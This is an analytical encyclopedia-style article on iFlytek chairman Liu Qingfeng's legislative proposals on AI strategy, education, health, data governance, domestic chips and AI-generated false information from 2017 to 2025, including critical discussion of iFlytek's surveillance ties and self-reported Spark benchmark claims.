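# Liu Qingfeng's proposals on AI safety, data security and governance

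## Liu Qingfeng, iFlytek and his proposals before ChatGPT, 2017–2022

Liu Qingfeng (刘庆峰) is a Chinese entrepreneur who founded and chairs iFlytek (科大讯飞), a company in Hefei, the capital of Anhui, that makes speech-recognition, translation and other AI products. He is also a deputy to the National People's Congress (NPC), China's national legislature, which meets in full each March. The Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference (CPPCC), a national advisory body, meets at the same time, and the press calls the two meetings the Two Sessions. Liu uses the occasion to file written proposals on where the state should spend on AI, what it should teach and which laws it should write. In later years, his proposals also covered how to deal with false AI output, lost jobs and dependence on foreign chips. iFlytek sells much of what he asks the state to buy, promote or regulate.

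Liu studied at the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC) in Hefei. *刘庆峰对话清北学子* (张, 2026) gives Liu's own account of what followed. In 1995 he worked on a speech-synthesis system that won a competition under the 863 Programme, the state's fund for high technology. In his first year as a graduate student he led a group of more than twenty people. He gave up a plan to study abroad because leaving would have interrupted the work. He founded iFlytek in 1999, while still a doctoral student, and expected a profit within two or three years. The company lost money for five years, recovered in 2004 and listed on the Shenzhen stock exchange in 2008.

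The Chinese state owns part of iFlytek and uses its products. China Mobile, the state-owned telephone operator, is the largest shareholder, and the city of Hefei is a major investor. In July 2019 iFlytek raised a further US$407 million from state investors. Schools, health authorities and police forces use its products. By 2017 the company had more than 70 percent of the Chinese speech-technology market, according to *Executive calls for national lab devoted to speech-based AI* (Fan, 2017). It is the best-known AI firm in Hefei, where the local government has long invested in technology companies, and the city's clearest example of university research turned into a business.

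### Perceptual and cognitive intelligence

Liu sorts AI into three layers, which Fan set out in 2017. Computational intelligence is storing and calculating. Perceptual intelligence is hearing, speaking and seeing, which means turning sound into text, text into sound, or an image into a label. Cognitive intelligence is understanding what words mean and reasoning from them. A program can accurately write down a patient's complaint with perceptual intelligence, but it needs cognitive intelligence to suggest a diagnosis. Liu held that machines already rivalled the human brain in the first two layers and that the third was much harder.

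iFlytek had made its name in the second layer and wanted to move into the third. Its 2024 corporate responsibility report, iFLYTEK (2025), lists the steps it counts as progress. In 2019 its system passed average human performance on SQuAD 2.0, a test in which a program reads a passage and either finds the answer to a question or recognises that the passage has none. In 2022 a single iFlytek model did the same on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions that call for some common sense. These are narrow tests, and a high score on either is weak evidence of understanding in general. The layers also describe tasks and leave open how a machine performs them. But the vocabulary lasted: when Liu argued for large models in 2023, he called them "cognitive intelligence" models, as Ma (2023), in *NPC deputy calls for more efforts toward China's large language models*, reported.

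### How a deputy's proposal works

An NPC deputy may file a proposal (建议) alone, on any part of the state's work. A bill (议案) needs the backing of a whole delegation or at least thirty deputies, must concern a matter within the NPC's own powers, and can end in a vote. Newspapers blur the distinction. The USTC newspaper Zhongguo Keda Bao called Liu's 2017 text a 议案 in *两会中的科大人* (2017), and the trade newspaper 中国贸易报 (2021) also used that word.

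After the session, the staff of the NPC's Standing Committee sort the proposals and send each one to the ministry or other body in charge of the subject. Under China's law on deputies, that body must reply to the deputy within three months, or within six if the matter is broad or difficult, but it doesn't have to adopt anything. The CPPCC, the advisory body, has a parallel procedure. Robin Li, the head of the search company Baidu and then a CPPCC member, told 环球网 (2017) that ministries answered conscientiously, sometimes adopting part of a proposal and sometimes explaining why they would not. He said that when he asked for more low-altitude airspace so that flights would run on time, the aviation authority sent him a long letter on what it was already doing about delays.

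A later policy that resembles a proposal is therefore poor evidence that the proposal caused it. Liu asked for a national AI strategy in March 2017, and four months later, on 20 July, the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (English text in DigiChina's *Full Translation*, 2017). But others had made similar requests. The reporter Liu Zheng recorded in *NPC deputy calls for national strategy to develop AI* (2017) that Lei Jun, the founder of the phone maker Xiaomi, called for top-down planning of AI on 6 March, the day before Liu Qingfeng's news conference. The chip engineer Deng Zhonghan, another USTC graduate, wanted a national AI laboratory. The premier's annual work report had also just named AI for the first time, so the government was already moving before any ministry could have responded to the three men.

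The government also influences deputies, who know its current priorities and write their proposals to fit them. Liu's proposals took up "new infrastructure" in 2020 and the "double reduction" of schoolwork in 2022, both already official slogans. Better evidence that he influenced policy would be a ministry's written reply accepting a specific measure, or a policy detail that first appeared in his proposal. Press reports from these years include his requests but not the replies.

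### The proposals of 2017 to 2021

The 2017 proposal was the broadest. Liu asked the central government to make "AI+" a national strategy, and Zhongguo Keda Bao counted nine requests in the proposal. They included a national AI laboratory, an industry alliance, technical standards and test methods, courses and job training, a plan to recruit talent abroad, a supporting legal system, and research on ethics. At his news conference, Liu said he wanted the laboratory to specialise in voice and speech, iFlytek's own field. The newspaper also cited a forecast, which it credited to the journal *Science*, that AI would replace half of the world's jobs by 2045 and 77 percent of China's. Liu thought this might take less than thirty years.

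Some of these proposals were realised in a form that suited iFlytek. In November 2017 the Ministry of Science and Technology picked the company to run the national open platform for speech AI, and iFlytek also lists a national key laboratory of cognitive intelligence. Baidu, whose chairman had lobbied for years for a project called China Brain, got a national laboratory for deep learning. The state was choosing leading firms for each branch of AI, and iFlytek, with most of the speech market, was an obvious choice with or without a proposal. The request for a legal system was less successful, and China had no general AI law by the end of 2022. The State Council later used the "AI+" name in its opinions on an "Artificial Intelligence+" initiative for 2025 to 2035, but the formula was older than Liu's use of it, since the government had run an "Internet Plus" policy from 2015.

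In September 2018 an interpreter who had worked at a conference in Shanghai wrote that iFlytek's screens had presented the human interpreters' words as machine translation. iFlytek denied any deception and said it favoured cooperation between people and machines.

That cooperation, under the name "human-machine coupling" (人机耦合), was among the requests Liu made the following March, which 徐, 赵 and 王 (2019) reported in detail. Liu acknowledged that machines still could not take in large amounts of data and improve themselves at once, and that unsupervised training, in which a system learns without labelled examples, remained hard to use in some applications. He therefore wanted more state support for mathematics, statistical modelling and brain science. Until that research produced results, he expected people and machines working together to bring AI into practical use and help fund the research.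 He also proposed a five-part talent plan covering basic science, original research, industrial development, applications and skilled technical work. *Efforts needed to support AI integration* (Ma and Ma, 2019) reports that he described AI as a new kind of infrastructure and urged investment in education and healthcare, two of iFlytek's main markets. The company had also invested in Cambricon, a Chinese designer of AI chips.

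China Daily's *IFlytek chief urges AI innovation* (2019) also reports Liu asking for infrastructure, innovation and talent. That year, Robin Li and Pony Ma, the head of the internet company Tencent, each filed a proposal on ethical rules for AI and other new technologies, according to South China Morning Post's *China's tech billionaires back ethical rules to guide development of AI*. Liu had raised both law and ethics in 2017, but in the reports from 2019 he argued for money, research and adoption.

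The pandemic delayed the 2020 session until May. By then, health authorities and local doctors in 18 provinces and regions, including Hubei, were already using iFlytek's automated telephone system to screen people for symptoms and give advice. A company interview from February, 零壹財經's *科大訊飛:未來幾年,是人工智能整個格局定義的窗口期* (2020), openly describes the business opportunities the outbreak had brought, above all in online schooling. Liu told the press in May that iFlytek technology had made more than 59 million follow-up calls in China. He also said, according to China Daily's *NPC deputy shares how AI can help fight virus globally* (2020), that a machine which had passed the national medical licensing examination in 2017 could act as a general practitioner. The examination result does not support that claim, because a written test does not cover examining a patient, noticing what the patient has not mentioned,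 or taking responsibility for a mistake.

Liu's 2020 education proposal was his most openly commercial of these years. According to 未来教育研究中心's *中国教育经济与基础教育创新信息简报* (2020), a digest of that session's education proposals, he wanted AI used in the state's model districts for "smart education", and inspectors to judge those districts partly on whether technology had cut the workload and fitted teaching to each pupil. Districts with good results would host visits from the rest of the country. The state would count such systems as major infrastructure and pay for more of them, and parents could pay voluntarily for personalised teaching content. Nearly every clause would benefit a company selling classroom AI. The proposal was easy to make partly because sparing teachers and pupils needless work was also official policy.

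In 2021 Liu asked for a national disease prevention system built on AI. As Zhou describes it in *Deputy calls for AI-powered system to bolster epidemic prevention capabilities* (2021), software would monitor patients' case data for signs of contagion and raise a warning when several sources showed them. Telephone robots would screen suspected cases and follow up confirmed ones, and a diagnostic program would search medical records for people doctors had missed. Human investigators would work alongside these tools. Liu also wanted support for research on the key technologies and said AI could help older people use digital services, according to Xinhua's *China should build AI-enabled disease prevention, control system* (2021).

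Liu's other request in 2021, 中国贸易报 reported, was for China to combine AI with basic software, chip design and chip production so that the whole supply chain would be under Chinese control. iFlytek had its own pressing reason to want this, since the United States had restricted its access to American technology in 2019.

### The eight proposals of 2022

Liu filed eight proposals in March 2022, and Zhongguo Keda Bao's *两会上的校友代表* (2022) summarises them all. In most of them, he proposed using AI to address a social problem already on the government's agenda.

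| Subject | What Liu asked for |
|---|---|
| Schools | National standards for AI teaching and learning devices |
| Adolescent depression | Screening of all school pupils; insurance cover for depression and counselling |
| National identity | AI for teaching the national common language and shared Chinese identity |
| Chronic disease | Wider use of AI by family doctors |
| Medical tests | Hospitals to accept one another's results |
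| Old age | Rehabilitation, safety and companion robots; more cultural and fitness services |
| Telephone calls | Live translation over 5G, with no app to install |
| Child-rearing | Lower costs for families; support for women's careers |

For depression, he proposed that the Education Ministry write a mental-health programme, that it and the National Health Commission build the screening platform, and that the health-insurance authorities cover treatment as they cover chronic illness. Survey figures supported the case for shared test results. Zhang (2022) reports that 73 percent of respondents had repeated an examination at a second hospital and 70.1 percent wanted hospitals to recognise one another's results.

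The proposal on school devices was the one most closely tied to iFlytek's sales. Liu suggested that the Education Ministry work with leading companies on standards for the new devices, and that fiscal authorities, schools and households all budget for them. iFlytek makes such devices, and Zhang's article includes a photograph of one. China Daily's *Suggestions and proposals from tech entrepreneurs* (2022) links the request to "double reduction", the policy of cutting homework and private tutoring. A device that assesses what a pupil already knows might well spare that pupil some exercises, but it might also replace the tutor with equipment that the family has to buy. A company that helps write the standard also has an early advantage in meeting it. In the same batch, Liu proposed lowering child-rearing costs, which is in tension with asking households to pay for more equipment.

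### Data protection and the laws of 2021

The press reported many requests for data protection at the Two Sessions between 2017 and 2022, most of them from people other than Liu. 零壹財經's *【两会看数字科技】科技大佬两会建言引关注* (2020) listed personal information among the four subjects Robin Li raised. The central banker Chen Jianhua asked for a Big Data Law covering collection, storage, use and sharing, according to 零壹財經's *【兩會看數字科技】關于大數據、人工智能等行業標准制定,代表委員建言獻策* (2020). In 2021 the China Association for Promoting Democracy, one of the country's minor parties, wanted stronger privacy rules, a law specific to AI and ways for companies to use shared data without seeing it. The Shanghai official Liu Yan, a deputy unrelated to iFlytek, warned that the details of COVID-19 patients and their contacts had leaked online.

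Liu Qingfeng was more interested in using data than in protecting it. He told 徐 and colleagues in 2019 that data was one of China's advantages in AI. In the February 2020 interview, his company said that whoever first meets a basic need with the best technology, and keeps receiving new data from it, pulls ahead. His proposals would have opened up such flows of data from hospitals, schools and telephone calls. In these reports, the closest he came to addressing data protection was his general request in 2017 for an AI legal system.

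China passed two data laws in 2021. The Data Security Law, in force from September, requires the state to grade data by importance and those who handle data to keep it secure, with regular risk assessments for "important data". The Personal Information Protection Law, in force from November, requires a lawful basis, such as consent, for handling personal information. It sets stricter terms for sensitive information, which includes health records, biometric data and all information about children under 14. To handle such information, a company must have a specific purpose and sufficient need, assess the risks beforehand and, where it relies on consent, obtain that consent separately. For a child under 14, the consent must come from a parent or guardian.

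These terms apply directly to Liu's health proposals. An outbreak is one of the law's exceptions to consent, so telephone screening during an epidemic has a legal basis. A permanent system that reads patients' records before any outbreak would need a different basis, such as a statutory duty of the health authorities. The depression screening Liu proposed in 2022, after the law took effect, would have gathered sensitive information about every schoolchild in the country. The summary in Zhongguo Keda Bao names the ministries and the insurance arrangements but does not mention parental consent, storage or who may see a result.

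Still, the two laws are closer to his position than their titles suggest. As quoted in *内地数据安全和个人信息保护新发展* (洪, 2023), the first article of the personal information law lists the "reasonable use" of information alongside the protection of rights, and the Data Security Law defines security as effective protection together with lawful use. The available evidence suggests that Liu had little influence on either law. The NPC Standing Committee had put both on its legislative plan in 2018, and the legal scholars Zhang and Ge (2019) had published a full draft of the personal information law, *Personal Information Protection Law (Expert Suggestion Draft)*, before he filed his health proposals.

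### Surveillance and the US Entity List

The sharpest criticism of iFlytek concerns its work for the police. In October 2017 Human Rights Watch reported that the Chinese authorities had collected tens of thousands of voice samples for use with iFlytek technology. Such a system converts a recording into a numerical pattern, called a voiceprint, and compares it with voices on a telephone line or in a public place so that the police can identify a speaker by name. Human Rights Watch objected that people had little means of refusing this or finding out about it. It wrote to iFlytek before publishing and said it received no reply.

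In October 2019 the US Commerce Department put iFlytek and other Chinese technology companies on its Entity List, which bars American firms from supplying them with controlled goods and technology without a licence. The department linked the companies to the repression and high-technology surveillance of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. iFlytek said the listing would not seriously affect its daily business because it had developed its core technology itself. The same concerns led the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to end a five-year research agreement with iFlytek in 2020, two years after signing it.

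iFlytek went on working in Xinjiang, and Liu made the work part of a proposal. The third item of 2022 cited a system for teaching the national common language and "the community of the Chinese nation" which the company had built from 2020 in Pishan, a county in the south of the region, with support from Anhui's aid office there. It was in regular use in 266 schools and kindergartens. A language-teaching program is a different product from a voiceprint database, and nothing in the report of the proposal connects the two. But Liu offered Pishan as a success for others to copy, two and a half years after the listing, without mentioning the accusations about the region.

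In 2021 China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology also named iFlytek, along with Tencent, for failing to correct privacy problems. The new laws cover ordinary consumer matters like this well, but their coverage of police voiceprints is less certain. Voiceprints are sensitive information because they are biometric, yet the personal information law does not require state bodies to notify the person concerned when doing so would impede their duties.

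## Large models, national strategy and the first rules, 2023–2024

The American company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and by the NPC session of March 2023 deputies were talking about it a lot. ChatGPT runs on a large model, a neural network trained on very large amounts of data that can do many different tasks. In an interview with 杨洁 (2023), *让行业享受AI红利 让每个人都有AI助手*, Liu said the technology might be the biggest leap AI had ever made. He admitted that China was behind. Several Chinese institutions had released large models, but in his view none had mastered the whole training sequence that produced ChatGPT. In that sequence, a developer trains the model first on general text, then on worked examples of tasks, and finally by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and it learns to give the kind they prefer.

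### The proposals of March 2023

Liu wanted leading companies to direct the effort to catch up, with universities and research institutes as partners. The state would pay for special projects and public computing centres. It would also build a national data platform. Liu's reason, given in the South China Morning Post's *China is playing catch-up in a ChatGPT world, Chinese lawmaker says*, was that ChatGPT's developers had been able to train on internet text and electronic books from American public libraries. Models would have to run on Chinese storage, processors and operating systems. He also suggested that industrial investment funds study OpenAI's contract with its shareholders, including Microsoft, for terms that favoured founders and key engineers.

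His health proposals that year were more specific and closer to iFlytek's own business. Liu asked the state to require the computer systems in local clinics to include live AI warnings about misdiagnosis and wrong prescriptions. He also proposed adding automated follow-up calls to the national standard for basic public health services, and counting them towards a family doctor's workload once the machine did as well as a person. By Liu's figures, 56,000 local doctors already used such a diagnostic system from iFlytek, and it had made more than 560 million suggestions.

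Liu's only request concerning AI's harms was for research into the social disruption it might cause, including job losses, and into how the government could guide the change. On data, he asked for pooling and access. Press accounts of his 2023 proposals do not mention an AI law, which he had requested in 2017. The government created a National Data Administration that year, but his proposal can't have prompted it because the plan for it went to the same session at which he spoke.

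### Spark against ChatGPT and GPT-4

iFlytek launched its own large model, Spark (讯飞星火), on 6 May 2023 and upgraded it on 9 June, 15 August and 24 October, according to 科大讯飞's *2023 年度董事会工作报告* (2024), the board's report on the year. Some users of an investors' forum suspected that Spark was ChatGPT under another name. iFlytek denied it. Liu, for his part, kept measuring Spark against whatever OpenAI had released.

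TechNode's *iFlytek claims its enhanced LLM is on par with GPT-3.5* (2023) and Pandaily's *iFlytek Unveils Large Model “Spark 3.0” Amidst Stock Price Hitting Daily Limit* reported Liu's claims for version 3.0. The figures for version 3.5 come from the company's quarterly results, 科大讯飞 (2024), and those for version 4.0 come from the broker 国信证券 (2024). The last row, on the X1 model, is based on a company blog post covered in The Star's *No need for Nvidia* (2025).

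| Date | Version | Claim | Test and tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 October 2023 | 3.0 | Better than GPT-3.5 in Chinese and equal in English; well ahead in mathematics | iFlytek; test not named |
| 30 January 2024 | 3.5 | Above GPT-4 Turbo in language, mathematics and speech; 96 percent of its level in code; 91 percent of GPT-4V's in understanding images | iFlytek; test not named |
| 27 June 2024 | 4.0 | First on 8 of 12 Chinese and English test sets, ahead of GPT-4 Turbo | Company account, repeated by the broker |
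| April 2025 | X1, upgraded | Equal overall to OpenAI o1 and DeepSeek R1 | iFlytek; test not named |

All of these results come from the company that sells the model. Nobody else can repeat a test that the company does not name, and a figure such as "96 percent" has no clear meaning without one. The board was more careful about version 3.5, writing only that it had come closer to GPT-4 Turbo. An outside publication, the Chinese edition of *MIT Technology Review*, named Spark the "smartest" Chinese model, according to 科大讯飞's *2023 年年度报告* (2024), but that ranked Spark only among Chinese models and is no evidence that it had matched GPT-4.

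In February 2024 Liu told employees that Spark would equal OpenAI's most advanced model within the first half of the year, according to TechNode's *iFlytek chair delivers confident speech to employees despite projected net profit fall* (2024). iFlytek released Spark 4.0 three days before that deadline. By then OpenAI had released GPT-4o, which iFlytek claimed to beat only at reading images and text in certain fields, such as medicine and finance. Even if iFlytek's claims are accurate, Spark matched ChatGPT only in October 2023, about eleven months after ChatGPT's release, and GPT-4 Turbo only in June 2024, nearly eight months after that model's release.

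These scores are now out of date. In October 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked second to Claude Opus 5.5 on the independent Artificial Analysis index, as Willison noted at the model's release. Newer American models have since passed it.

### The move to Huawei's chips

iFlytek had been on the US Entity List since 2019, and in October 2022 Washington went further. It restricted sales to the whole of China of the most powerful AI chips, including Nvidia's A100, and the restriction also covered chips made abroad with American technology. For a time Nvidia sold Chinese customers the A800, a version with slower connections between chips, until new American rules closed off that supply in October 2023.

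Caixin's *iFlytek Redirects $337 Million to Boost Domestic AI Computing Amid U.S. Sanctions* (2025) dates iFlytek's full commitment to Chinese chips to the 2022 rules. By March 2023, Liu had told 杨洁 that the company had begun to move both its training servers and the servers that answered users. He said that innovating on foreign foundations was like building a tower in someone else's yard.

On 24 October 2023 iFlytek and Huawei announced Feixing One (飞星一号), a cluster of 10,000 Huawei Ascend processors intended for models with a trillion parameters, the numbers a network adjusts during training. Spark 3.5, released in January 2024, was the first version of iFlytek's model trained entirely on the cluster. 科大讯飞's *2025年年度报告* (2026) defines Spark as a model launched on 6 May 2023 and trained on a wholly Chinese cluster, which cannot be true of the versions that preceded Feixing One.

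Besides chips, training a large model requires suitable software and storage. The calculation is divided among thousands of processors that constantly exchange results, so one slow part delays the rest. Nvidia's customers get mature software for this. iFlytek and Huawei put several hundred people on a joint team to rewrite basic routines, such as matrix multiplication, and get more out of each Ascend chip. Storage was also difficult. Huawei describes training sets of tens of billions of files, usually scattered over separate systems. When a machine fails, training restarts from the last saved state, so engineers need to save and reload the model quickly.

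Liu later estimated the delay at about three months for each model's development, according to Jiang, in *Tech war*. He also said that the Ascend 910B had reached 73 percent of the A800's efficiency in training, up from 25 percent at the end of the previous year. Earlier accounts from the company and the press were more favorable. At the October 2023 launch, Feng, in *iFlytek experiences significant stock loss despite good news*, described the 910B as similar in performance to the A100, and Caixin cites a claim of 90 percent for the whole platform. A chip's useful output in a long training run matters more to a developer than its rated speed, and Liu's later figures suggest that the early ones were too favorable.

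iFlytek's profit excluding one-off items fell by 71.74 percent in 2023, to 118 million yuan, and the board blamed spending on large models and on replacing foreign technology. In the first quarter of 2024, the company spent about 300 million yuan more on this work than a year earlier. Its net profit fell by 242 million yuan that quarter, but roughly half of that came from weaker returns on financial holdings, including its shares in Cambricon.

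iFlytek and Huawei announced a second platform, Feixing Two, in October 2024, together with Spark 4.0 Turbo. In September 2025 iFlytek assigned 2.4 billion yuan of a planned 4-billion-yuan share sale to renting Chinese computing power. Liu had treated American pressure as a reason to build at home, and repeated the argument when he presented version 4.0, as tech360.tv reported. The decision did protect iFlytek from a later cut-off: when Washington moved to restrict Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025, the company could point out that it trained without Nvidia.

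### The national plan Liu proposed in March 2024

In March 2024 Liu asked for a national development plan for general AI (通用人工智能). *Deputy calls for national plan for AGI development in the country* (Ma, 2024) uses the term for AI that can do many kinds of task, from writing essays to finding faults in programs, which is a lower bar than matching a person at everything. The plan would build on the government's 2017 AI plan and fix the weaknesses that generative AI had exposed. Global Times' *China ought to formulate AGI development plan* (2024) put the number of proposed measures at nine. The table below lists the main requests from the fullest version, published by China Trade News (2024).

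| Subject | What Liu asked for | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Base models | Five years of special funding for compute, data and algorithms | Promotes AI |
| Compute | Local governments to finance computing centres with special bonds | Promotes AI |
| State buyers | State-owned firms to give Chinese models priority; only "self-controlled" models in sensitive and strategic fields | Promotes Chinese AI; restricts foreign models |
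| Shared data | A national platform for public data, books, recordings and industry data, cheap for national laboratories and leading firms | Promotes AI |
| Industry | First uses in finance, manufacturing, cars, tourism, government, education and medicine | Promotes AI |
| Abroad | Multilingual models for Belt and Road countries | Promotes AI |
| Evaluation | Official standards and regular tests of large models | Could do either |
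| Research | How models acquire new abilities; trustworthy training; brain science; quantum computing | Mostly promotes AI |
| Law | Faster drafting and review of laws on general AI | Could restrain AI |
| Ethics | Research projects on ethics and the humanities | Could restrain AI |

Liu specified a period, a means of payment and a list of industries in his requests for money, but gave law and ethics only a clause each. He did not propose any duties for developers, types of system to ban or an agency to enforce the rules. Drafting a law faster might as easily have helped the industry as held it back. The State Council had already put a draft AI law on its work plan in 2023.

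Liu's proposal on evaluation has more substance. He complained that developers tuned their models to climb the rankings and that unreliable commercial tests were disturbing the market. He wanted national institutions and leading companies to publish a credible standard together. A common test run by an outsider would have answered the main objection to iFlytek's own scores. But letting the leading companies help write it would have weakened the remedy, because iFlytek would have helped design a test of its own models.

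His rule for sensitive fields would have favoured iFlytek even more directly. In the statement that Jiang reported, Liu said iFlytek was probably the only Chinese developer to insist on domestic chips. If "self-controlled" included the chips used in training, the rule would have excluded most of iFlytek's Chinese competitors as well as the foreign ones. Even so, security is a fair reason for a government to avoid a model that a foreign supplier can switch off.

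A brokerage report on iFlytek, *联手华为，打造国产 AI“Wintel“联盟* (2023), estimated that government demand for machines combining a model with the hardware to run it could exceed 450 billion yuan by 2027. The estimate is optimistic because it assumes that 30 percent of some 33 million official computers would be connected to such machines, at 1.8 million yuan for every 40 users. Liu owned 5.54 percent of iFlytek at the time, after selling some of his shares in August 2023.

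The premier announced an "AI Plus" initiative on 5 March 2024, the day Liu presented his plan to reporters, so Liu was asking for more of something the government had already decided to do. Another deputy, Zhang Yunquan of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, wanted the state to coordinate work on a "sovereign" large model, according to South China Morning Post's *‘Two sessions’ 2024* (2024). The State Council's 2025 AI Plus opinions are the nearest thing to the plan Liu wanted.

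### Sora, o1 and open models

OpenAI had shown Sora, which makes video from written descriptions, three weeks before the 2024 session. Liu told Ma that China should concentrate its resources on the "main battlefield" of large language models, where it lagged behind the United States, and he did not ask for a Chinese version of Sora.

Liu expected general AI to grow out of a strong base model and its uses in industry, each improving the other. Basic research would run alongside, and he hoped that advances in brain science or quantum computing would let China overtake its competitors. iFlytek's plans for 2024 added models that handle images and sound, and AI in robots. Much of this is sensible, but it leaves open how anyone would recognise general AI when it arrived. It also leaves the danger of such a system for later study.

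Liu's research priorities in March 2024 included reinforcement learning and systems that learn by themselves. That September, OpenAI released o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before it answers. iFlytek responded with X1, a reasoning model trained on Huawei chips, and declared the upgraded version of April 2025 equal to o1.

iFlytek gave away less than it sold. On 30 January 2024 it released Spark 13B, a model with 13 billion parameters, as open source, so that other developers could run and adapt it on their own machines. The company kept the full version 3.5 to itself. It had adapted the open model to Chinese processors and published it through the community around MindSpore, Huawei's AI programming framework, which gave outside programmers a reason to learn Huawei's tools. Liu's request that spring for state help with open-source communities would have served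 the same end.

### What the Interim Measures required

By then the Chinese central government had written its own rules, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect on 15 August 2023. Sun and Zeng point out in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* that these were China's first binding regulation on generative AI. The measures apply to anyone who offers a generative AI service to the public in China, including through an interface that other companies build on. iFlytek was therefore a provider both when it ran the Spark chatbot and when it let other businesses connect to the model.

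A provider must take its training data from lawful sources, respect intellectual property and have a legal basis for using personal information, as the 2021 law also requires. It must also work to make the data more accurate and diverse. Output must uphold "core socialist values" and may not, for example, incite subversion, damage the country's image or spread ethnic hatred. If the model produces illegal content, the provider must stop and remove it, correct the model and report the matter. Other duties include labelling synthetic images and video, protecting what users type in and keeping children from depending too much on the service.

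Article 17 adds a security assessment and an algorithm filing, in which the provider registers a description of its system with the authorities. An earlier draft required the assessment for every service offered to the public. The final text limits it to services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, according to the Library of Congress (2023). A general chatbot falls within that group. iFlytek opened Spark to the general public in September 2023, a few weeks after the rules took effect, so it had presumably cleared both steps. The evidence it submitted is not public, so outsiders cannot judge how Spark's training data met the standard.

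Zou and Zhang conclude that the Measures mainly address the safety of information content. The Measures exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public, so they would not cover a dangerous ability that appeared in the laboratory until the company turned the model into a public service. Separate trial rules on ethics review, in force from December 2023, did cover research and called for algorithms to be fair, transparent, reliable and controllable.

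### The essay on the learning device

In October 2023 a parent found an essay called "Lin Xiangru", after a statesman of ancient China, on one of iFlytek's study tablets. The essay called Mao Zedong narrow-minded and intolerant for starting the Cultural Revolution. *IFLYTEK suffered from "censorship" and lost 12 billion yuan in one day* (Tongzhou Old Cat, 2023) reports that when the parent complained, customer service replied that it had passed review. The story spread on 24 October, while Liu was in Hefei presenting Spark 3.0 and the Huawei cluster.

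Reuters' *Shares in China's iFlyTek tumble after reports AI-powered device criticised Mao* treated the case as an example of how unpredictable generative AI can be, though Reuters could not verify the parent's account. Liu said instead that a supplier had put the essay on the device for a trial while the essay was still under review. iFlytek deleted it and punished both the supplier and some of its own staff. If Liu was right, Spark had not written the essay, and the fault was an ordinary editorial error. His account also contradicts customer service's answer that the essay had already passed review.

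The shares fell by 10 percent that day, the most the exchange allows, and the company lost about 12 billion yuan in market value. The essay was probably not the only cause. iFlytek had just reported an 82 percent fall in quarterly profit, and its shares had dropped 5.1 percent on 20 October (Shi, 2023, *IFlytek’s Shares Drop After AI Firm's Third-Quarter Profit Sinks on Higher LLM*). They had been falling since June.

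"Safety" in this case meant keeping a forbidden political judgement away from children. The Communist Party's own resolution of 1981 held Mao chiefly responsible for the Cultural Revolution, so the essay caused trouble more for disparaging his character than for blaming him. Liu's remedy was to put the large model's content-review system on the tablet as a stricter filter. The filter may well catch similar essays, but it does not check whether the tablet explains fractions correctly or what it records about the child using it. Feng found that many parents were still dissatisfied and wanted more effective measures.

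Five months earlier, in May 2023, a false article written with a chatbot had hurt iFlytek itself. The article, about how the company gathered users' data for AI research, spread online. iFlytek's shares fell more than 9 percent during the day and closed 4.26 percent down, according to South China Morning Post's *Chinese artificial intelligence firm iFlytek blames chatbot-generated article for sudden share price*. The company threatened to sue the people behind the chatbot-written article.

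## False AI output, deepfakes and insurance against job loss, 2025

At the NPC session of March 2025, Liu was one of many delegates worried about false text and images made by AI. That January, the Chinese start-up DeepSeek had released R1, a reasoning model free to download. According to Zhu in *The slippery slope*, the internet commentator Lan Xi complained that DeepSeek was ruining the Chinese internet with invented history and artists' journeys that never took place. Liu filed his most specific proposal on AI safety, which deals with what he calls hallucinated data (幻觉数据), meaning false text from large models that spreads online and may end up in later models.

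### How a false claim spreads

A model hallucinates when it writes something plausible that contradicts the facts or the material it was given. 石霖, who works on AI safety at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, explained the cause at a seminar covered by 马俊 in *人工智能幻觉,怎么破?*. The model keeps choosing a likely next word and has no separate way to check which answer is true, so one wrong word can lead to more. 蒋, 鲁 and colleagues at the University of Hong Kong tested 37 Chinese and American models in *警惕 AI“信口开河”* and found them better at staying faithful to the user's material than at avoiding factual errors.

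Liu is concerned that false AI-generated text, once published, gets back into AI systems. A developer may collect it as training data, or a chatbot that searches the web may retrieve and repeat it, which is much faster. *New sources of inaccuracy* discusses a case from February 2025 in which Google's AI Overview, the summary above its search results, presented an April Fools' joke about microscopic bees powering computers as fact. The false text began as satire rather than an AI error, so the case shows only that search tools repeat false text they find. Liu also argues that better reasoning by AI models makes the problem worse, because a false claim is harder to recognise when it comes with a logical explanation.

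Liu proposed a trusted, regularly updated database of sources and knowledge, labels showing how credible information is, and tools to detect and trace false output. He also proposed that regulators and platforms regularly clear out false data. The table works through an invented example in which a chatbot tells a patient that a trial of 400 people in Nanjing found a herbal tea safe to drink with blood-pressure tablets, when no such trial took place.

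| What happens to the claim | Where Liu's remedies would act | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot invents the trial | It checks the database, finds no such trial and drops the claim | The same check would drop a real trial that the database lacks |
| The patient posts the answer on a forum, and two websites copy it | Software flags the post as probable AI text and traces all three pages to it | Rewording can defeat both tools |
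| A second chatbot searches the web and finds three pages that agree | Low credibility labels put them below hospital and journal sites | A respected site may have copied the claim too |
| A developer collects the pages for training | The labels tell the developer to leave them out, or a platform has already deleted them | Deleting a page does not change a model that has already learned from it |
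| The new model repeats the claim and explains why the tea ought to be safe | The database check applies again | The user sees a good explanation and no page to trace |

The database would help the most here because it could stop the claim at both the beginning and the end. Clearing would help the least unless it happens before the next developer collects its data.

### Research on training with AI-written text

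The best-known experiment on the training route is by Shumailov and colleagues, in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They trained a small language model, with 125 million parameters, on Wikipedia articles, then had it write the training set for the next model, and repeated this for several generations. The models got steadily worse, but the decline was slight when the researchers kept 10 percent of the original human text in each round.

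In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues changed one condition by keeping all the human text and adding each generation's output to it. The models did not collapse. This is closer to what developers do, because old books and web pages remain available after chatbots write new ones. Neither experiment tests Liu's main fear, because both measured how well a model predicts ordinary text. A model could do that very well and still present the Nanjing trial as real.

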